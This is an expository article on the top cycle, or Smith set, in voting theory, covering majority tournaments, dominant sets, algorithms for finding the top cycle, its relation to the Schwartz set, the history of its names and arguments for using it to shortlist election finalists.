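# The top cycle (Smith set) and its use for choosing finalists in elections

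## Majority comparisons and elections without an overall winner

The top cycle, or Smith set, is the smallest group of candidates who would each beat every candidate outside the group in a head-to-head majority vote. It is a concept in social choice theory, the study of how people who want different things can reach one decision. If one candidate would beat all the others, the top cycle contains only that candidate. Otherwise it has several members, and an election could send only them to a final round.

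There is little dispute over how to decide an election between two candidates. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only two-candidate rule that meets a few mild conditions, among them equal treatment of the voters and of the candidates. Nearly all common voting rules reduce to majority rule when only two candidates stand, according to *Tournament Solutions*, a handbook chapter by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein. With three or more candidates, these rules can choose different winners. One old approach is to compare the candidates two at a time and work out who would win each two-candidate election.

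### Ranked ballots, margins and tournaments

Comparing every pair of candidates requires more information than a vote for a single candidate. On a ranked ballot, the voter lists the candidates from best to worst, which shows how that voter would vote between any two of them. A voter who ranks D first, then A, then B, then C would support D against anybody, A against B or C, and B against C. With *n* candidates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, or six for four candidates and 45 for ten, and a single set of ranked ballots decides them all. In public elections, many voters rank only some of the candidates. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, treats the unranked candidates on such a ballot as tied for last place.

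The margin of candidate x over candidate y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x:

margin(x, y) = (voters who rank x above y) − (voters who rank y above x)

Candidate x beats y head to head if the margin is positive, loses if it is negative, and ties if it is zero. No pair can tie when the number of voters is odd and every voter ranks every candidate.

An election with 15 voters and four candidates, A, B, C and D, will serve as an example throughout. The voters fall into three camps:

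| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | D, A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

To compare A with B, go down the table and see which of the two stands higher in each row. The six voters in the top row and the four in the bottom row prefer A, and the five in the middle row prefer B, so A wins 10–5. The other five pairings work the same way:

| Pairing | Voters for the winner | Result | Margin |
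|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 6 + 4 | 10–5 | 5 |
| B beats C | 6 + 5 | 11–4 | 7 |
| C beats A | 5 + 4 | 9–6 | 3 |
| A beats D | 5 + 4 | 9–6 | 3 |
| B beats D | 5 + 4 | 9–6 | 3 |
| C beats D | 5 + 4 | 9–6 | 3 |

The first column alone is the majority tournament, which records who beats whom when there are no ties. The word comes from round-robin tournaments in sport, where every team plays every other team once. Formally, a tournament is any list of results in which exactly one member of each pair beats the other. It leaves out the size of the wins, so B's 11–4 victory over C counts as much as C's 9–6 victory over A.

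Whether to ignore the margins of victory is an old question. Borda and Condorcet, the two founders of the modern theory of voting, both studied head-to-head comparisons in the 1780s. Borda added up all the votes a candidate received across the pairings. Condorcet used the votes in each pairing only to find its winner, then discarded the totals (Barnett, 2021, *The French Connection*). The top cycle also depends only on who wins each pairing, though several of the rules for choosing one winner from it use the margins as well.

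### Condorcet winners and Condorcet losers

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, and a Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every other. An election can have at most one of each, because two candidates cannot both beat each other. It may also have neither.

In the example, D is a Condorcet loser, losing all three pairings 9–6. D also has the most first choices, with six against five for B, four for C and none for A. Under plurality rule, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, D would win if voters named their favourites. The nine voters who put D last are a majority, but they split their first choices between B and C, and a plurality count ignores their lower rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the possibility of electing a Condorcet loser is the most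 pervasive problem with plurality rule, which is still the most widely used voting method.

Borda opened his 1784 paper on elections with the same complaint. In his example, 21 voters choose among three candidates. A has eight first choices, B seven and C six, and all 13 voters who do not put A first put A last. A leads the plurality count but loses to both B and C by 13 votes to 8, and Borda concluded that the voice of the electors "would exclude" A. He compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

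Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 gives a sharper example. Of 60 voters, 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. But when the full rankings are used to compare the candidates in pairs, C beats A 37–23 and B 41–19, while B beats A 35–25. C is therefore the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices, and A is the Condorcet loser despite having the most. Borda and Condorcet both used their examples to argue that voters should rank the candidates. Head-to-head majorities are enough to decide both elections, since C is the Condorcet winner in each. In Borda's election, C also beats B 13–8.

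### Condorcet's paradox

In the 15-voter election, head-to-head majorities do not settle the matter. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so none of the three is a Condorcet winner, and D is a Condorcet loser. The smallest election with a circle of this kind has three voters and three candidates:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each candidate therefore wins one pairing 2–1 and loses the other 2–1. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

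Condorcet's own first example again used 60 voters, with the same 23, 19 and 18 first choices but different lower preferences. In it, A beats B 33–27, B beats C 42–18 and C beats A 35–25. He called such a result contradictory but did not think it spoiled the method. Barnett recounts that Condorcet spent several pages on a procedure for electing someone anyway, though later readers have found one of its steps too vague to follow with confidence.

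Felsenthal (2010) says the paradox arises because the majorities consist of different people. In the 15-voter election, the camps of six and four prefer A to B, the camps of six and five prefer B to C, and the camps of five and four prefer C to A. Each camp is on the winning side twice and on the losing side once, so there is no single majority whose ranking could be adopted. Majorities can therefore be circular even when every voter's own preferences are consistent.

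Whichever candidate wins, a majority of voters would prefer someone else. If A wins, nine voters would prefer C. If B wins, ten would prefer A. If C wins, eleven would prefer B. If D wins, nine would prefer any of the other three, so D loses every head-to-head comparison. A, B and C form the top cycle of this election.

### McGarvey's theorem

Majorities could in principle form many patterns besides a ring of three candidates with a fourth below them. McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that every tournament is the majority tournament of some set of ranked ballots.

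The proof constructs the ballots one pair of candidates at a time. Suppose there are four candidates and A must beat B. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, A, B. Both put A above B, but they disagree on every other pair, so together they give A a margin of two over B and leave all other pairs tied. Adding two such voters for each pair, with the winner chosen to match the desired tournament, produces exactly that tournament. This takes *m*(*m* − 1) voters for *m* candidates, or 90 for ten candidates. One more voter, with any ranking, makes the number odd without reversing a result, since a single ballot cannot overturn a margin of two.

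The theorem means that the designer of a voting rule cannot rule out any pattern of cycles in advance. All ten candidates may belong to one cycle, or three may form a cycle and each beat the other seven, who form cycles of their own. A rule that decides by majorities has to give an answer in each case. Holliday also cites a 1987 result by Bernard Debord that every table of margins arises from some set of ballots. (If all voters rank all candidates, the margins must be either all odd or all even, because each equals the number of voters minus twice the losing side's votes.) The designer of a rule that uses margins therefore cannot assume that the weakest win in a cycle will be narrow.

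Only very small electorates are limited in which tournaments they can produce. Three voters, one for each ranking in the running example, produce the same tournament as the 15. Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven candidates, but not every tournament on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed by computer search that five voters can produce every tournament on twelve candidates but not every tournament on 22. A committee of five may therefore be unable to produce some complex patterns, though three members are enough to produce a cycle of three candidates. In an election with thousands of voters and a handful of candidates, these limits have no practical effect. The theorem does not show how often real voters produce cycles.

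### Reducing the field and then choosing

Since majority comparisons may not single out one candidate, they can instead be used to narrow the field, with the final choice made another way. Many selections already have two stages. French presidential elections go to a runoff between the two leading candidates when nobody wins more than half of the first-round vote. Alaska has held general elections among four candidates whom voters chose in an earlier round. Literary and film awards usually have a shortlist, which is the standard example in *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020). Either stage may be a vote, one person's decision or an automatic procedure. In voting theory, a rule may likewise select a set of winners from which one is picked later. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) mentions that a lottery, a chairperson or a committee could make that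 choice.

The two stages need different tests, since one can judge the first by whom it excludes and the second by whom it elects. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026), in *Shortlisting*, similarly separate standards for the shortlist from standards for the final decision. For the final decision, they ask whether the choice from the shortlist would still be a good one by the voters' preferences over the whole field. But they think a shortlist can be flawed even when the result is good. If it omits a project that half of the voters approve, that project's supporters may feel manipulated and not take part next time, even though a full list would have produced the same winner.

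The 15-voter election shows why it helps to keep the tests separate. Under the French system, D and B would go to the runoff with six and five first choices, and B would win 9–6. The second stage works properly, since it rejects D, the Condorcet loser, by a clear majority. But the first stage eliminates A, the only candidate who beats B, and whom ten of the 15 voters prefer to B. A first stage that kept A, B and C would exclude only D, and nine voters prefer each of the other three to D. The second stage would then be harder, because whichever candidate it elected, a majority would prefer one of the other two.

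## What the top cycle is and how to find it

### Dominant sets

A dominant set is a non-empty group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. In the 15-voter election, A, B and C form a dominant set because each of them beats D 9–6. No group of just one or two of them qualifies, because it leaves out a candidate who beats one of its members. A group that includes D has to include everybody, because D beats nobody. The whole field is always a dominant set, because no candidate is outside it. This election therefore has two dominant sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}.

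The definition places no condition on the results inside the group, which may contain a cycle or a clear order. But a single loss to an outsider disqualifies the group, however many other comparisons its members win.

Dominant sets are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove this by contradiction in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*. Suppose X and Y are dominant sets and neither contains the other. Then X has a member x not in Y, and Y has a member y not in X. x beats y because X is dominant, and y beats x because Y is dominant. Two candidates cannot beat each other, so no such pair of sets exists.

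The dominant sets of an election therefore form a series, each inside the next, and no two are the same size. The series has at least one set, because the whole field of candidates is dominant, and it has a smallest set, because the number of candidates is finite. So every election has exactly one smallest dominant set, which is called the top cycle.

An election can have many dominant sets or few. If the majorities rank ten candidates in order with no cycles, there are ten dominant sets: the top candidate, the top two, and so on up to all ten. If six candidates form two cycles of three, and everyone in one cycle beats everyone in the other, the only dominant sets are the winning cycle and the set of all six candidates.

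The argument works only if the number of candidates is finite. Brandt and colleagues give an example with one candidate for every whole number, where the candidate with the larger number always wins. The candidates from 10 upwards form a dominant set, and so do those from 1,000 upwards, but there is no smallest dominant set.

### Chains of wins and strongly connected components

When there are no ties, the top cycle can also be defined as the set of candidates who reach every other candidate. A candidate x reaches y if a chain of head-to-head wins leads from x to y. In the 15-voter election, D reaches nobody, but A reaches C despite losing to C, because A beats B and B beats C.

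Every member of the top cycle reaches every other candidate. To see why, let S be the set containing some candidate y and everyone who reaches y. A candidate outside S must lose to everyone in S, because a win over any of them would start a chain leading to y. S is therefore a dominant set, so it contains the whole top cycle. Every member of the top cycle other than y thus reaches y, and this holds for any choice of y.

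Conversely, no outsider reaches a member. A chain from an outsider to a member would have to include a step where an outsider beats a member, and the definition of a dominant set rules this out.

A third definition uses graph theory. Each candidate is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pairing to the loser. A strongly connected component is a group of points that can all reach one another by following arrows, and that no other point can join. Every candidate belongs to exactly one component, sometimes alone. All the arrows between two components run in the same direction, because arrows in both directions would let everyone in the two groups reach one another, making them a single component. The components cannot form a cycle for the same reason. They therefore have a single order in which everyone in a higher component beats everyone in a lower one, and the top cycle is the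 highest component.

The members of the highest component are the candidates who reach everybody, so this component is the top cycle. In the 15-voter election, the highest component is {A, B, C} and the next is {D}. The dominant sets are the highest component, the highest two together, the highest three together, and so on. Any majority tournament is therefore a ranking of groups of candidates, and every cycle lies within a single group.

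### A single cycle through every member

Without ties, a top cycle has either one member or at least three. If it had two, one of them would beat the other as well as every candidate outside the set. That candidate would be a Condorcet winner and would form a smaller dominant set alone.

If the top cycle has three or more members, they can all be arranged in one cycle in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. This follows from Camion's theorem, published by Paul Camion in 1959, which applies to any tournament where each member can reach every other through a chain of wins.

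The proof starts with the longest cycle among the members. At least one cycle exists because if x beats y, a chain of wins also leads from y back to x. This chain stays inside the top cycle because no outsider beats a member, so a chain that left could not return. Suppose the longest cycle leaves out some members.

- A left-out member v might beat some candidates on the cycle and lose to others. Somewhere around the cycle, a candidate who beats v then stands directly before one who loses to v. Inserting v between them makes a longer cycle, which contradicts the choice of the longest.
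- Otherwise, every left-out member either beats everyone on the cycle or loses to everyone on it. Call them the uppers and the lowers. If no lower beats an upper, then the uppers form a smaller dominant set, or the cycle itself does if there are no uppers. That contradicts the definition of the top cycle, so some lower *l* beats some upper *u*. Now take two neighbours on the cycle, x and y, where x beats y. Since x beats *l*, *l* beats *u* and *u* beats y, inserting *l* and *u* between x and y makes a longer cycle, again a contradiction.

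The longest cycle therefore includes every member.

A similar argument shows that each member of a top cycle of three or more belongs to a cycle of exactly three. A member x must lose to another member, or x would be a Condorcet winner. It must also beat another member, or the rest would form a smaller dominant set. If every member who beats x also beat every member who loses to x, the members who beat x would form a smaller dominant set. So x beats some member w, who beats some member z, who beats x.

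The order of the candidates around the cycle has no special significance. Suppose five candidates sit in a circle in the order P, Q, R, S, T, and each beats the next two clockwise. Then P, Q, R, S, T and P, R, T, Q, S are both cycles of wins. A cycle also has no natural starting point. If we cut it just before any member and list the lower components after the cycle's members, we get a complete ranking in which each candidate beats the one directly below. In the 15-voter election, the three such rankings are A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D.

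The top cycle also consists of exactly the candidates who head at least one admissible ranking. *The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected questions, calls a ranking admissible if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and at least one more. The ranking A, B, C, D agrees with the majority on every pair except A and C. Any ranking that puts C above A must disagree with the majority on A and B or on B and C, so A, B, C, D is admissible.

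### Basic properties

The top cycle has a single member exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, because a dominant set with one member consists of a candidate who beats everyone else.

A Condorcet loser is never in the top cycle if there are at least two candidates. The other candidates all beat the loser, so they form a dominant set, and the top cycle lies inside it. This excludes D in the 15-voter election and the plurality winners in the examples Borda and Condorcet used to criticise plurality rule.

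If more than half of the voters rank every member of a group above every other candidate, each member beats every candidate outside the group on those votes alone. The group is therefore a dominant set and contains the top cycle, even if these voters disagree about the order within the group. So if a party's supporters are a majority and rank all its candidates above all others, every finalist will belong to that party, no matter how many candidates it runs or how its supporters split their first choices.

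The top cycle can be smaller than any group of candidates that a single majority ranks above all the others. In the election from Condorcet's *Essai*, 35 of the 60 voters prefer both B and C to A, so a majority ranks the group {B, C} above A. No majority puts C alone in first place, but C is the Condorcet winner and so the only member of the top cycle. This is possible because a candidate can win each pairwise comparison with a different majority.

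Every member of the top cycle also wins more comparisons than any outsider, and so has a higher Copeland score. If the top cycle has *k* of the *n* candidates, each member beats at least the *n* − *k* outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the *n* − *k* − 1 other outsiders. The candidates with the highest Copeland score are therefore always in the top cycle. The top cycle also contains several narrower sets that theorists have proposed as alternatives.

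### Finding the top cycle from the scores

The gap in scores makes it possible to find dominant sets using only each candidate's number of wins. Because the inequality in the last paragraph holds for any dominant set, a dominant set of size *k* must consist of the *k* candidates with the highest scores. The remaining step is to find which values of *k* give a dominant set.

Any *k* candidates play *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves. Each of these gives one point to someone in the group, whoever wins. The *k* candidates also play *k*(*n* − *k*) comparisons against outsiders, and the group collects all of those points only if every member beats every outsider. The sum of the group's scores therefore cannot exceed

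*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k*(*n* − *k*)

and it equals this number exactly when the group is a dominant set. To find the top cycle, sort the candidates by Copeland score from highest to lowest, add up the scores from the top, and stop at the first *k* where the sum reaches the number. Candidates with equal scores may go in any order, because a dominant set never separates them.

In the 15-voter election, A, B and C win two comparisons each and D wins none:

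| *k* | Candidates counted | Sum of scores | Sum needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 2 | A, B | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The sums agree for the first time at *k* = 3, so the top cycle is {A, B, C}.

In a larger example, changing one result out of 45 increases the number of finalists from one to ten. Suppose ten candidates are numbered from 1 to 10 and the lower number wins every comparison. Candidate 1 has nine wins, so the test stops at *k* = 1 and candidate 1 is the Condorcet winner. If candidate 10 beats candidate 1 instead, the scores become 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The sum is then one point short at every *k* from one to nine, and the test stops only at ten. All ten candidates are in the top cycle, since each beats the next and the last beats the first.

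The test is fast. Computing the scores means reading each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 results once, and the sorting and adding that follow take less time. The running time is therefore proportional to *n*², which is linear in the size of the table of results, since the table has about *n*² entries. With 100 candidates, there are only 4,950 pairings. In a real election, most of the work is counting the ballots for each pair.

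The handbook chapter by Brandt and colleagues describes two other methods with the same running time. The first starts with the highest scorers and keeps adding any candidate whom some member of the current group fails to beat. In the ten-candidate example, it starts with candidates 1 and 2, adds 10 because 10 beats 1, and then adds the rest because 10 does not beat them. The second uses a standard algorithm for finding strongly connected components, such as Robert Tarjan's, and takes the component that beats all the others.

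### Short proofs of membership

A losing candidate's supporters may want to know why someone else is a finalist, but the full table of results is a long explanation. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) looked for the smallest sets of results that guarantee a candidate is in the top cycle, however the remaining comparisons turn out. No result can be removed from such a set without losing the guarantee.

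They proved that every such collection contains exactly *n* − 1 results and forms a tree rooted at the candidate, with exactly one chain of wins from the candidate to each of the others. In the 15-voter election, three results are enough to show that A reaches everyone: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats D. This would hold even if the other three results (C against A, B against D and C against D) were all reversed.

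The listed results must link the chosen candidate to every other candidate through chains of wins. Otherwise the list would prove nothing, because the candidates out of reach might win all their unlisted comparisons against those within reach, and the chosen candidate would then not reach everyone. If two chains arrived at the same candidate through different last wins, one of those wins could be removed and the chosen candidate would still reach everyone. Each candidate other than the chosen one therefore loses exactly one listed comparison, which makes *n* − 1 in total.

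With ten candidates, nine of the 45 head-to-head results are enough to prove that a candidate is in the top cycle, while proving that a candidate has the highest Copeland score can take as many as 36. Anyone can check that a candidate is in the top cycle by following the chain of wins from that candidate to each of the others, without recomputing the top cycle. Contet and colleagues suggest showing voters these chains as a drawing or a short list of sentences.

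Finding the top cycle without such help is slower. Contet and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Maiti and Dey that any method that checks results one at a time may need to check a number proportional to *n*². Somebody must find the right chains before there is a short proof. The proof also cannot show that one finalist is stronger than another, because the shortest proof has the same length for every member of the top cycle.

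Proving that one candidate is a finalist does not identify the others. To establish the complete list of finalists, one has to show that each of the *k* members beats each of the *n* − *k* outsiders, because an outsider who beat even one member would reach everybody, and that the members all reach one another. By Camion's theorem, *k* results are enough for the second part when *k* is at least three. The total is then *k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*, or 24 results for three finalists out of ten candidates. The 15-voter election requires all six of its results.

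### Ties and the Schwartz set

The definition of the top cycle stays the same when some pairings end in a tie. A tie is not a win, so every member must still beat every outsider outright. The proof that dominant sets are nested still works, because it relies only on the fact that two candidates cannot beat each other. The score test also works if each tie gives both candidates half a point. In the definition by chains, a tie must count as a link, just as a win does. With ties, a top cycle can have two members, for example when two candidates tie with each other and both beat everyone else.

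Removing the second voter from the three-voter example of Condorcet's paradox leaves two voters, who rank the candidates A, B, C and C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so A beats B 2–0. They disagree about the other pairs, so C ties with both A and B. No candidate beats both of the others, and no two candidates both beat the third, so the top cycle is {A, B, C}. The scores are 1½ for A, 1 for C and ½ for B. Their running totals of 1½, 2½ and 3 first match the required 2, 3 and 3 at *k* = 3.

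B is a finalist even though it beats no one and both voters prefer A. The Schwartz set is a variant that leaves B out. A group of candidates is undominated if no outsider beats any of its members, and minimal if it contains no smaller undominated group. The Schwartz set is the union of all the minimal undominated groups. Here nobody beats A or C, so {A} and {C} are both minimal undominated groups. Any undominated group containing B must also contain A, because A beats B, so it isn't minimal. The Schwartz set is therefore {A, C}.

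Without ties, a group that no outsider beats must beat every outsider, so the Schwartz set and the top cycle are the same. Even with ties, the Schwartz set lies inside the top cycle. Suppose a minimal undominated group had a member outside the top cycle. Every member of the top cycle beats that candidate, so the group would have to include the whole top cycle. The top cycle would then be a smaller undominated group inside it, so the original group would not be minimal.

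The Schwartz set can also be defined by chains made only of wins. A candidate belongs to it if they reach everyone who reaches them. Brandt and Lederer simplify this too far in a footnote, where they describe the members as the candidates who reach every other candidate through wins alone. In the two-voter election, no candidate would fit that description, because A reaches only B, and B and C reach no one.

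Two further examples show how ties affect the Schwartz set. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. The Schwartz set is {A}, even though A is not a Condorcet winner, and the top cycle contains all three candidates. In a five-candidate example from the complexity paper by Brandt and colleagues, X beats three candidates and loses only to Y, who ties with those three. X has the highest Copeland score, at 3 against Y's 2½, but the Schwartz set contains only Y. The candidate with the highest Copeland score is therefore always in the top cycle but can be outside the Schwartz set.

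The top cycle and the Schwartz set reflect different views of what a tie means. According to the handbook chapter by Brandt and colleagues, the top cycle contains every candidate who would belong to it under at least one way of breaking the ties. If the missing second voter returned to the two-voter election with the ranking B, C, A, both ties would break and all three candidates would form a cycle, but a first stage using the Schwartz set would already have excluded B. The top cycle is therefore the more cautious choice when a missing ballot or counting error might have caused a tie. The Schwartz set better suits a committee that regards its ties as final and wants a shorter list, though it fails some consistency conditions that the top cycle meets.

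How often the choice between the two sets matters depends mainly on the number of voters. Suppose an even number of voters each have an equal chance of preferring either of two candidates. The probability of an exact tie is 37.5% with four voters, about 8% with 100 and about 0.08% with a million. These figures are high for a large election because they are based on a perfectly balanced electorate. If each voter had a 51% chance of preferring one of the two, a tie among a million voters would be practically impossible. With an odd number of voters, ties arise only if some ballots leave candidates unranked. A committee of four therefore needs to decide in advance which set to use, but the two sets will hardly ever differ in a city's mayoral election.

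### The names and their history

Several people arrived at the top cycle independently, which explains why it has so many names. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, used a version of it in a voting procedure in 1876. In *Majority rule and allocation* (1961), Ward described both the top cycle and the Schwartz set while studying series of majority decisions.

In *A Note on Condorcet Sets* (1971), the statistician I. J. Good defined the smallest dominant set and aimed to prove that it always exists and is unique. Good credited the looser idea of a dominant set to C. J. Goetz, who had suggested it in conversation under the name "Condorcet set". An election can have several dominant sets, so Good looked for an extra condition that would single one out. Requiring each member to lose to another member was not enough, even if each also had to beat another member. In Good's counterexample,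 the field of six candidates in two cycles of three, both the winning cycle and the whole field meet these conditions. Good therefore required that no part of the set beat all the rest of it, which leaves only the smallest dominant set.

Good's proof of existence has a gap, though the theorem is correct. The proof starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes one who beats nobody still present. Good assumed that such a candidate exists whenever the remaining group is not yet the smallest dominant set. In the example of two cycles, everyone beats somebody, so the procedure stops at once with all six candidates. Removing the whole losing cycle in one step repairs the proof. In general, one can keep replacing a group with any smaller part of it that beats the rest, and this must end because there are finitely many candidates.

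Good also noted that the threshold for a win can be set higher than a simple majority. Raising it can make the smallest dominant set larger. In the 15-voter election, A, B and C each beat D with 60% of the votes. If a win required two-thirds, none of them would beat D, and the smallest dominant set would include every candidate.

The most common name, the Smith set, comes from the mathematician John H. Smith, but he did not define the smallest dominant set. His 1973 paper, *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, is mainly about voting rules that award points for ballot positions, and about how a rule should behave when two groups of voters combine. It includes a broader form of Condorcet's principle: if every candidate in a group beats every candidate outside it, the collective ranking should place the whole group above the others. This condition applies to every dominant set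 and to the whole ranking. In *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* (1977), Peter Fishburn narrowed it to require only that the winner come from the smallest dominant set, and called this "Smith's Condorcet Principle".

The Schwartz set is named after the political scientist Thomas Schwartz, who defended it as a standard of rational choice in *Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum* (1972). In *The Logic of Collective Choice* (1986), he discussed both sets, calling the top cycle GETCHA and the Schwartz set GOCHA. Brandt and Lederer list two more names for the top cycle, the "Good set" and Amartya Sen's "weak closure maximality" from 1977. Goetz and Good preferred the name "Condorcet set", but *The Condorcet set* later used it for the admissible rankings themselves, with the top cycle containing only the candidates who head them.

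## Arguments for letting only the top cycle into the final

The first stage sends every member of the top cycle to the final and excludes everyone else. Four arguments support this, based on majority rule, the protection of strong candidates, consistency between choices and the way parliaments vote. All four rely on head-to-head majorities, so supporters of the Borda count raise the same objection to each, that the size of a win should matter as well.

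### The majority principle

The simplest argument is that majority rule should decide who is excluded. If a majority prefers x to y, y's supporters have no grounds for complaint when x stays in the race and y does not. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) call the underlying idea the majority will principle and quote Thomas Jefferson on the duty of "submitting our opinions to the will of the majority".

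Every finalist beats every excluded candidate, so whichever finalist wins, a majority prefers the winner to each excluded candidate. In the 15-voter election, D's six supporters may dislike the result, but most voters prefer the winner to D. If a shortlist is not a dominant set and there are no ties, some excluded candidate beats some finalist. If that finalist wins, a majority would have preferred the excluded candidate. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set, so it is the shortest list that always prevents this.

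But when there are several finalists, a similar complaint applies to each of them. Whoever wins, a majority prefers one of the others, and that majority can be larger than any majority against an excluded candidate. In the 15-voter election, eleven voters prefer B to C and ten prefer A to B, but at most nine prefer any one rival to D. D therefore has a better claim than B or C if candidates are judged by the largest majority against them. One well-known rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) report in *Choosing from a weighted tournament* that its winner can lie outside the top cycle.

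Defenders of the top cycle can answer that the eleven voters who prefer B to C can still vote for B in the final, which they couldn't do if B were excluded. Excluding D denies no majority that chance, since no majority prefers D to anyone. This answer assumes that which of two candidates a majority prefers matters more than how large the majority is.

### Protection from candidates who cannot win

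A second stage cannot elect someone whom the first stage has lost. The top cycle never loses a Condorcet winner, who is always its only member. Shortlists based on first choices can, as an example from Foley and Maskin shows:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45% | Red, Purple, Blue |
| 25% | Purple, Red, Blue |
| 30% | Blue, Purple, Red |

Purple beats Red 55–45 and Blue 70–30 head-to-head, but has the fewest first choices. Purple therefore misses the top-two runoff, in which Red beats Blue 70–30. If Blue had not stood, Purple would have won.

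Something similar happened in Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. By Foley and Maskin's figures, Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 41% of first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 31% and 28%. Voters preferred Begich to Palin by 53.5% to 33.5%, and to Peltola by 46% to 43%. The remaining ballots ranked neither candidate in the pair. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, but the count eliminated him first and Peltola won. A top-two shortlist based on first choices would also have left him out.

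The top cycle also stays the same if an excluded candidate withdraws or if voters change how they rank the excluded candidates against each other, as Brandt and Lederer point out. Neither change affects how a finalist compares with any remaining candidate, so the finalists still beat everyone outside their group and remain a dominant set. No smaller group of finalists can become dominant, because it would have to beat the other finalists. It would then have beaten them before the change too, along with all the excluded candidates, so it would already have been dominant.

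Under a top-two shortlist, by contrast, a Condorcet loser can change the winner. In the 15-voter election, the shortlist admits B and the Condorcet loser, D, and B wins. If D withdrew, D's six supporters would move to A, giving A six first choices, B five and C four. A would then beat B 10–5 in the runoff.

A rule that admitted every candidate would also never exclude a Condorcet winner, so this argument does not favor the top cycle in particular. The protection also does not cover changes among the finalists. If A withdrew from the 15-voter election, B would beat both remaining candidates and C would lose its place in the final. A new candidate can change the list of finalists by beating just one of them. Suppose E enters, beats C, and loses to A, B and D. E joins the top cycle because it beats C, and D joins because it beats E. A party could therefore gain from nominating an extra candidate,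 but only if that candidate could win a majority against a finalist.

### Consistency between choices

Another argument concerns whether a rule's choices from different possible groups of candidates fit together. If a person chooses by a fixed ranking, their favourite from the whole field remains their favourite when other candidates drop out. This satisfies a requirement that the economist Amartya Sen called α: anyone chosen from a large group must also be chosen from every smaller group within it that includes them.

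A cycle makes α incompatible with majority rule. If a rule chose A from {A, B, C}, α would require it to choose A from {A, C}, but C wins that comparison 9–6. B and C also each lose a comparison, so the rule could not choose anyone.

In 1976, Bordes proposed keeping a requirement that works in the opposite direction, from smaller groups to larger ones. As Brandt and Dong (2022) restate it in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, if the choice from the whole field includes any member of a smaller group, it must include everyone the rule would choose from that group alone. For example, a committee that shortlists any local applicant must also shortlist everyone it would have picked if only locals had applied.

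Suppose also that the rule chooses the majority winner from any pair. Then anyone who beats a finalist must be a finalist too. In the 15-voter election, A beats B, C beats A, and B beats C, so admitting any one of them means admitting all three. Admitting D also means admitting all three, because each of them beats D. The rule has to choose someone, so it must admit A, B and C.

The same reasoning works in any election. For any finalist z and any member x of the top cycle, a chain of wins leads from x to z. Following the chain back from z adds each candidate on it to the final, ending with x. Every rule that meets the two requirements therefore admits the whole top cycle. The top cycle itself also meets them. If one of its members belongs to a smaller group, everyone in that group's own top cycle has a chain of wins to this member, and through this member to everyone else, so they all belong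 to the full top cycle. The top cycle is therefore the smallest list of finalists that the requirements allow.

Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, start from a different test, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which is a standard condition for consistent choice in economics. Under WARP, someone who once selects x and rejects y must never select y when x is available. The top cycle fails this test because it selects only A from {A, B} but selects both A and B from the whole field. Their weaker version forbids only a full reversal, which means selecting x and rejecting y in one choice but selecting y and rejecting x in another.

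Any rule that always selects a dominant set passes the weaker test. If x is in the set and y is not, then x beats y, so the rule cannot select y and reject x in another group. Ehlers and Sprumont also proved a converse. If a rule satisfies their axiom, there is a fixed record of head-to-head results under which every selection consists of some candidate and everyone who reaches that candidate. When there are no ties, such a selection is always a dominant set. In the 15-voter election, the axiom allows only {A, B, C} or the whole field. Further simple axioms narrow the selection to the top cycle.

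*Choice functions and hard choices* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) discusses the condition that if every member of one group beats every member of another, a choice from the two groups together must come entirely from the first. Bordes's requirement includes every member of the top cycle and this condition excludes everyone else, so together they select exactly the top cycle. The paper also applies the idea to one person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and prefers all three to w. On one view it describes, this person can justifiably choose any of x, y and z, despite the cycle.

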